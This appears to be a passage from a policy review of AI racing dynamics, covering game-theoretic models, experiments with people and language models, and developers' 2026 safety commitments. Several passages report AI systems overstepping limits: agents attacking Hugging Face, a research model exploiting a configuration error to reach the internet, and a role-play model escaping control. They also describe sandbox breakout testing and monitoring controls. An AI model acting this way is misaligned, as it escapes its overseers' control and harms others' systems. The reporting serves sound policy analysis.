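### Changing the payoffs: liability and shared prizes

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses won't work unless the payoffs change. His first remedy is private liability, which only the deploying state or company would pay. Because the follower doesn't share this cost, it doesn't cancel out. In a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2D, the combined loss of both sides, raises the threshold for deploying first to the level that is best for both sides together. In the example with D = 100, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

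Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin (2D), or collect it after human extinction. He therefore proposes that developers put money into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account before deployment, and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Even an amount well below 2D would raise the threshold somewhat. For disasters that society could survive, 2D is a more realistic target.

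The formula charges the liability only if the AGI is misaligned, whereas a developer would forfeit the proposed bond for any uncertified deployment. A guaranteed loss of 2(1 − π)D, or 40 in the example, would raise the threshold as far as a liability of 200 that the developer has a 20% chance of paying. This makes the bond more affordable, but a developer with a certificate would forfeit nothing, so the remedy depends on how reliable the certificates are. Tan also warns that a developer who expected to dominate the world might think the bond worth forfeiting.

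His second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets a share S of at least (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), neither side deploys before it is in their joint interest. This minimum is 40% in the example. As the catastrophe gets worse, it approaches 50%, an equal split that would remove any advantage in being first.

One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a single race. Firms in their model value donated profits less than profits they keep, but may still rather see profits donated than see a rival win.

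The earlier leader, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, chose a safety level of 0.4. If firms consider giving the prize away to be 40% as bad as a disaster, and both pledge 71% of the prize, the leader can choose complete safety because its rival has much less to gain by overtaking it. This removes the 60% chance of a disaster that would destroy the whole prize, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 even though it keeps less than a third of the prize. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

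Greater danger doesn't make firms slow down on their own, but it makes them more willing to sign an agreement to donate the prize, which would slow them down. Bova and colleagues calculate how much firms can dislike the donations and still gain by pledging the entire prize before they know who is ahead. Two firms with a maximum capability of 2 gain if they consider the donations less than 42% as bad as a disaster when enmity is 0.5, or less than 71% as bad when enmity is 1.

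Such an agreement would still need every serious competitor to sign, and Bova and colleagues suggest that it should take effect only when all of them have. Enforcement is harder, because a company or state that had just won a race to AGI might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

### Three labs and a common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster labs would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers the final stretch of development, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that devotes a larger share finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

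Delay helps because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period, for labs to accept it. Under a rule that binds every lab, no lab falls behind by waiting, so the only cost is that profits come later, which is 0.25% a month in Gan's calibration. A lab that waits alone is also less likely to win the prize, which raises its cost to 2.75% a month. It also counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, a third of the total for the three labs, so it will accept the delay only if a month reduces the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. This is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

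| Scenario | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the final stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

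These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the strength of the competition to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how much an early arrival would have to matter for labs to race this fast, but not whether they would. No strength of competition makes labs settle on a 50% share if the final stretch takes less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

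The common rule is also extreme, since it almost stops capability research. Labs still reach the end within six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months.

When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25% and recalibrates the model, a common rule reduces that chance to 3.8%. This is a difference of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the more dangerous case. Competition for the prize also accounts for less of the difference, 44% rather than 65%. Each share is an average over two orders of calculation, because the result depends on whether one first removes the competition or first makes each lab count all the harm its own research could do.

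In this model, greater danger slows these labs only if waiting makes the next step safer, so its effect depends on its cause. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. This suggests that danger had been holding them back. Yet they also speed up if safety research becomes 25% less productive. They then learn too little from a month of waiting to justify the delay, so they spend 95% of their compute on capability research, the most the model permits, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, even a common rule wouldn't slow development, because delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems.

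More safety spending has a similar limitation. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs would increase their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, it would be 4.1%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, covers safety controls but not speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

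One lab's restraint lowers the risk much less than a common limit would. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as if the same limit bound all three labs. With a smaller prize, rivals could even respond to a little restraint by speeding up. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two racing labs to 81% with four.

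### When transparency helps

In the single-race model, where each team chooses its safety level only once, teams that know more about one another often take greater risks.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, and this usually reverses the effect. Suppose each firm learns about its rival's work only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm could then race in secret while its rival continued to pace. By the time the rival noticed and began to race, the first firm would have a lead that the rival couldn't close. A longer lag would make this lead larger and increase the temptation to race in secret.

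Under their formula, with the earlier values (α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and a 30% discount rate), pacing can survive a lag of up to about four months at a hazard of 0.11, and up to about 22 months at 0.15. Pacing is impossible at any lag if the hazard is below 0.10 and possible at every lag if it is at least 0.25, so transparency matters most when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as staff from METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment.

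Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race but cause trouble near the end. A state that can verify its rival is years from AGI has no need to hurry, but a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing. The argument is plausible, but he doesn't derive it from his equations, which don't include monitoring.

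Information about firms' capabilities that makes a race more dangerous can also make an agreement easier to reach. In Bova and colleagues' model, the leader that chose a safety level of 0.4 would gain from some windfall clause as long as it considered the donations no more than 71% as bad as a disaster. Before the firms knew their capabilities, the limit was 42%. Firms that signed early would therefore seldom want to withdraw after learning their capabilities.

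Gan considers a much stronger form of transparency, in which labs publish their research findings as well as their level of capability. If every lab did so immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would then bring all three labs to the end sooner and raise their danger in the same proportion, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Audits of safety spending would not have this effect, because they wouldn't stop a lab from gaining a lead.

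In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Labs could delay their releases or keep their best work private, and a lab that did either would regain an advantage from speed. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings, so open publication might slow the three labs while helping everyone else catch up. It covers only the danger of misaligned AI and omits the harm that other people could do with published methods.

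## Laboratory experiments and role-playing exercises

Models of AI races assume that developers respond to payoffs in particular ways. Researchers can check some of these assumptions by paying people to play a simplified race. The players aren't AI executives and the stakes are small, but researchers set the payoffs and can change one rule at a time.

### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them at random. (Han also led the earlier simulations of a multi-round race.) Each player ran a company and, in every round, chose "safe" or "unsafe" development at the same time as the other player. Both then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development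 by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Unsafe development also earned players more in each round. If both players were safe, each earned 1 point, and if both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 points (£2) for the player who had gone furthest, which was shared if players tied.

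The danger came at the end. A winner who had always been unsafe lost everything from the race with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and tied players faced it too. A player who lost the race faced no risk at all. Over the expected nine rounds, players who never changed their choice would earn these averages:

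| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 10% level, a player earns more by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At the 60% and 90% levels, two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones. But a player can exploit a rival who is always safe by making a single unsafe move, which is enough to win. In a nine-round race at the 90% level, that move carries only a 10% risk and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Permanent mutual safety is therefore never an equilibrium in this game.

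People chose unsafe development 64% of the time at 10% risk and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered two predictions before collecting any data, and the results supported neither. They had expected people to choose unsafe development less often at 90% risk than at 60%, and they had expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play.

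The researchers added the 10% version later, after people had not behaved as their original model predicted. Players played unsafely more often in this version than in the other two, but the difference was only just statistically significant. South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10%, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that greater private danger makes people more careful.

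### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. They hadn't registered these analyses in advance, which raises the risk that a pattern arose by chance. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice (the chance of choosing unsafe divided by the chance of choosing safe).

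In the fullest regression, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of choosing unsafe by 1.8 (coefficient 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. This estimate applies to a player who had just played safe and was roughly level with the rival. In simpler regressions that average over all situations, the coefficient is 0.83 or 0.86, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

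The pattern is less clear in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which gives each pair its own usual level of unsafe play. The coefficient is then 0.282, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But pairs could also differ because their members responded to each other early on, so this regression may understate the response.

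The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 when both players have just made safe choices. Each step behind therefore multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out each player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reverses, and players who are further ahead are more likely to choose unsafely again.

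Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who take risks out of habit. Comparing leaders with followers therefore confuses this habit with the effect of leading. A computer opponent that moved at random would more cleanly test how people respond to a rival and to their own position. Fernández Domingos and Han present their coefficients as associations, not as proof that one move causes the next. The factors they measured leave most of the variation between choices unexplained.

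### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this race, each against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The title calls the players frontier models, but five of the seven come from their makers' smaller or cheaper lines. These five chose unsafe development at the following rates, with the human rates for comparison:

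| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 chose it almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its average implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. This pattern earns a pair of players the most if they never change their choice.

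GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it played differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%. The strongest predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

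People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into 11 groups of similar sequences. People's sequences fell into all 11 groups, while Opus 5's fell into two. However, the study compared 340 people with 60 runs of each model, and running one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times. The narrow range would matter if many companies relied on the same model for advice, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

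In the instructions for five of the seven models, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The boldest description raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious. An operator's instructions could therefore change a model's behaviour in this game far more than the payoffs did in most cases.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. Its choices could also change when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. The rates in the table are for particular models given particular prompts, and may be a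 poor guide to how those models would behave in real development work.

Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results do not clearly support the theoretical result that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. But the experiment is a poor test of it, because Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs in each round changed with the number of players.

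### A shared disaster at an uncertain threshold

In the race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) used a game in which a disaster hurts everyone. The two economists designed it with climate change in mind but did not mention the climate to the players, who were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Ten groups played each of four versions.

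Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool, and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students also had a separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody left with a loss.

With the threshold at 150 chips, the students could meet it by contributing 15 each. This would cost each student €6 and earn them €7.50 from the pool, leaving everyone with €12.50. If nobody contributed, everyone would end €4 down. Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

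Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 chips. In each of the other two, one student gave far less than promised. When a computerised spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, all ten groups still reached the known threshold. When the wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, nine groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster, and the tenth had only a 7% chance. Results were similar when both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. When only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed an average target of 166 chips, but their groups contributed an average of 77.

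The incentives explain the collapse. If everyone else has contributed their share towards a known threshold, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer also gets €0.05 from the pool, so an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

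In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then asked how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation. They reused two of the earlier versions and recruited 300 more students to play three versions with narrower ranges. The second column below shows how much an additional expensive chip is worth to its buyer if the other students have done their part.

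| Threshold, in chips | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Average contribution | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 groups safe, 6 with a 30–80% chance of escape |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | Disaster certain for all 10 groups |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | Disaster certain for all 10 groups |
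| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | Disaster certain for 9 groups, 1 with a 7% chance of escape |

In theory, cooperation can hold if contributing a chip is worth at least the chip itself, which requires the range of possible thresholds to be no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Results differed sharply above and below this width. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty and raised contributions by half, but every group still suffered the loss. Groups avoided the loss only when the range was narrow enough to make each person's contribution worthwhile.

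According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage. Researchers disagree about whether groups do worse when they don't even know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups did better with known odds and others that found no significant difference.

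### What carries over from climate to AI

The students knew what a chip was and the range in which the threshold lay, whereas AI developers have no such range for general capability and disagree about what to measure. If the experiments are a guide, a shared fear of crossing an unknown threshold is unlikely to restrain developers when each bears the full loss from slowing down. Non-binding promises would not be reassuring either, since most students broke theirs when the threshold was very uncertain.

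Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not weaken cooperation in the experiment, where the loss was always at least €10, enough to make cooperation worthwhile. This might suggest that developers needn't agree on how bad a disaster would be to cooperate. However, some critics of AI risk doubt that there would be any disaster, and the experiment didn't include that possibility.

Danger also accumulates differently in AI development than in the chip game. In the game, as with carbon emissions, contributions add up, so one student can make up for another's shortfall. In AI, the danger may depend mainly on the most advanced system. If so, four careful developers couldn't compensate for a fifth that crossed the threshold alone. But a leading developer's restraint might achieve far more than one chip among 150, and a few companies may find it easier to agree than nearly 200 countries.

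Nobody in the chip game won a prize for crossing the threshold. A student who contributed less saved a few euros at most, whereas the first company or state to reach AGI might gain an enormous advantage. A precisely known threshold could even become a target for racing developers. AI is therefore a harder case than the experiments, and their successes with a known threshold are weaker evidence about AI than their failures.

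The students also contributed only once and learned what others had done too late to respond. Developers make many decisions over several years and can respond to what they see of their rivals, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, climate treaties should rely on enforcement, such as trade restrictions on countries that do not join.

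### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing games give players many more options than laboratory experiments do. Players can form alliances, impose sanctions or threaten war, and a moderator decides what follows. A non-profit organisation runs one such game, Intelligence Rising, to explore how AI could affect world politics. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

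The game began in a fictional 2026, with teams that included the United States and China. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. The teams distrusted one another and spent their resources on making AI more capable, and none of them funded safety research that turn. Eventually one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control by exploiting weaknesses in computer security, and killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

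The game ends with the world reaching general AI unprepared. The players chose the export ban, the neglect of safety and the deployment, but the rules and the moderator supplied the rapid breakthroughs and determined what an unsafe model would do. TIME notes that the organisers expect very powerful AI within a few years, think it is likely to be dangerous, and built both assumptions into the rules. The extinction at the end is therefore not evidence that extinction is likely.

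The players' choices are more informative but hard to interpret. This was one session with 12 people, who had a few hours to make decisions that would take real governments months, and who lost nothing real if the game ended in catastrophe. They may also have taken risks because doing so made the game better. To estimate how often teams neglect safety, researchers would need to run many sessions with different players, vary the rules and record the results in the same way each time.

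The organisers admit the game is a flawed tool for prediction. Ross Gruetzemacher, the professor who moderated the session, said he wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. A game can serve that purpose without being accurate. It can also suggest hypotheses to test, such as that cutting a rival off from chips makes it more willing to fight, or that teams abandon safety research once they believe the goal is close.

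The US government has used similar methods. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told TIME that he began planning in 2022 for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. The exercises show that senior officials took the possibility of a race seriously, but outsiders can't learn from the results because the details are classified and Sullivan would not reveal how the exercises ended.

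### Which assumptions the experiments test

In Han and colleagues' simulations, developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Fernández Domingos and Han applied the same kind of simulation to their own experiment. With strong copying, it predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, according to figures from Pham and colleagues. People in the experiment were much less sensitive to risk. The simulation matches their behavior only when copying is very weak. At that level, a simulated developer that compares itself with another whose strategy earns 50 points more switches to that strategy only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

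In the earlier simulations, regulation had no effect once the private danger was high enough. In the experiment, however, people at the highest level of danger still acted unsafely more than half the time. If companies behaved similarly, regulation could be useful well beyond the conditions under which the simulations found it effective.

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms match a rival that speeds up. Players' choices were associated with their rivals' previous moves, which fits this assumption, although the size of the association is uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a larger lead makes the leader safer has much less support, because the effect of position changed direction from one situation to another.

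Neither kind of experiment tests the danger of crossing a threshold unknowingly. Players in the race saw their risk on the screen and chose between options labelled "safe" and "unsafe". The students in the chip game didn't know exactly where the threshold was, but they knew that it existed and what would happen if they missed it.

Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter rivals from racing also remains untested. The race experiment had a prize but only private risk, and the chip game had a shared disaster but no prize. The difference affects the incentives a great deal, because a player can escape a private risk by losing the race. In the 90% version, a player whose rival is always unsafe can choose safe once, copy the rival from then on, and finish half a step behind. That player averages about 17 points, while one who matches the rival from the start ties for first and averages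 only 7.

An experimenter could make both players lose everything when the winner suffers a setback. By Tan's reasoning, people would then race harder, because staying behind would no longer protect them. People who cared about their rival's losses might instead become more careful.

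## What competing AI developers have done

AI developers' own conduct is more direct evidence of how they treat their rivals than experiments with students and online volunteers, which can't show what real developers do. It is also harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, publish the rules they follow when they train or release a dangerous model, and both have rules that change depending on what competitors do.

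### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, and speed up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

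The framework lets OpenAI relax these safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it.

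The argument for the clause is that a careless rival raises the danger whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. This makes sense for misuse, because a terrorist can use the less protected model. It makes less sense for a model that pursues the wrong goals, which the clause also covers, because one company's uncontrolled AI doesn't make another's any safer to release.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a trailing team wins by taking fewer precautions than the leader. OpenAI's clause forbids that, but it lets OpenAI lower its precautions almost to the level of a careless rival's. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and this judgement doesn't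 have to meet the clause's conditions.

The framework also required OpenAI to halt development of any model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, as its model Astra approached that level, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with Astra's abilities and the breach, not with a rival's release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. It began releasing Astra two days later. This didn't necessarily break the 2025 rule, which allowed development to continue once OpenAI had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided what would satisfy the rule, while it had a nearly finished product to sell.

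Anthropic more openly cited competition when it changed its rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. In the replacement, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models.

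Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes some commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
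| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

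Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or one that helps double the pace of AI progress.

These commitments closely resemble the behaviour that game theorists predict. Anthropic promises to be careful if it has a comfortable lead, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and to show restraint if its competitors do, like a player in a stag hunt. It promises the least in the last row of the table, which describes an actual race.

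Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because it thought careless developers were likely to overtake a careful one that paused, though it acknowledges that this has not happened yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment. He thinks the Wall Street Journal oversimplified when it blamed competitive pressure, but wasn't wrong. The policy is good evidence that a leading developer expects rivalry to limit how careful it can be. It is weaker evidence that rivalry was the only reason for the change, because a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could also blame its competitors.

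### Testing time and release dates

If developers are racing, we would expect them to spend less time on tests when a rival is close. The Decoder mentions 2025 reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Competition could explain this, but OpenAI's framework contains another explanation. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models with less new training, so it releases them more often. It therefore relies on automated tests and adds slower expert investigations when its safety group requests them. A model adapted from one below the High level usually needs no extra safeguards.

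A shorter review might mean that the developer rushed, or that the model had changed less and so took less time to check. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how long each review took and how much the model had improved. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests for major releases, but not how long they took.

Release dates are even harder to interpret. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models between 1 and 3 September 2026, but chance alone can produce such clusters, even if the companies aren't reacting to one another. Suppose eight developers each independently have a one-in-thirty chance of releasing a model on any given day. If we divide a year into three-day periods, there is a 42% chance that at least one period contains releases from four or more developers. The chance is only about 1% for four developers named in advance, but nobody named these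 four in advance. Real developers may also have common reasons to choose the same week, such as a new generation of chips or the end of the summer holidays.

OpenAI could hardly have built and tested Astra in response to a rival's launch two days earlier. It could have moved Astra's launch by a few days to compete for attention, but this would matter for safety only if it skipped tests to do so. Better evidence would be an internal schedule that a developer changed after a rival's announcement and a record of the tests it then skipped.

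### The pauses of 2026

Some AI developers slowed down on their own in 2026, although a simple theory of racing predicts that none will. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills.

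OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training of all its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI barred internet access during training, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It has also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company is deliberately pacing its development and that its new safety requirements slow releases.

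Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing needs. If this applied to all of OpenAI's work, the same chips would do about 17% less work. A developer that cared only about speed would not willingly accept that loss.

But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. A developer bears such losses alone, so they can deter it even in Tan's model, where a shared catastrophe does not. The pauses are therefore better evidence that developers respond to threats to their own business than that they would hold back for everyone's sake.

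The pauses were also short. The September one lasted less than two weeks, whereas evenly matched firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example might wait about a year for safety to catch up. A developer can stop for two weeks without losing its place in the race, so OpenAI's conduct doesn't show whether it would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Their statement is useful testimony that rivalry speeds up development, since they work under that pressure. But they were also arguing for a policy,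 and people who wanted to race had no reason to sign.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, his two main reasons were that AI systems were helping to build their successors faster than safety research could keep up, and that the Hugging Face attack had exposed weak safeguards. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access, that developers coordinate their pace, and that countries then cooperate. He did not ask for a halt, and Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators.

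*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026).

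An executive risks little by endorsing an essay. None of the executives pledged a particular speed, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most students broke their pledges when they didn't know where the threshold lay. The executives' motives are also hard to separate, because a developer near the front could benefit from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Amodei wanted the American companies to stop racing one another while still competing with China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, his essay also expressed a wish to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, which Chinese state media criticised.

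### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four layers of control. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems
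- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check them too
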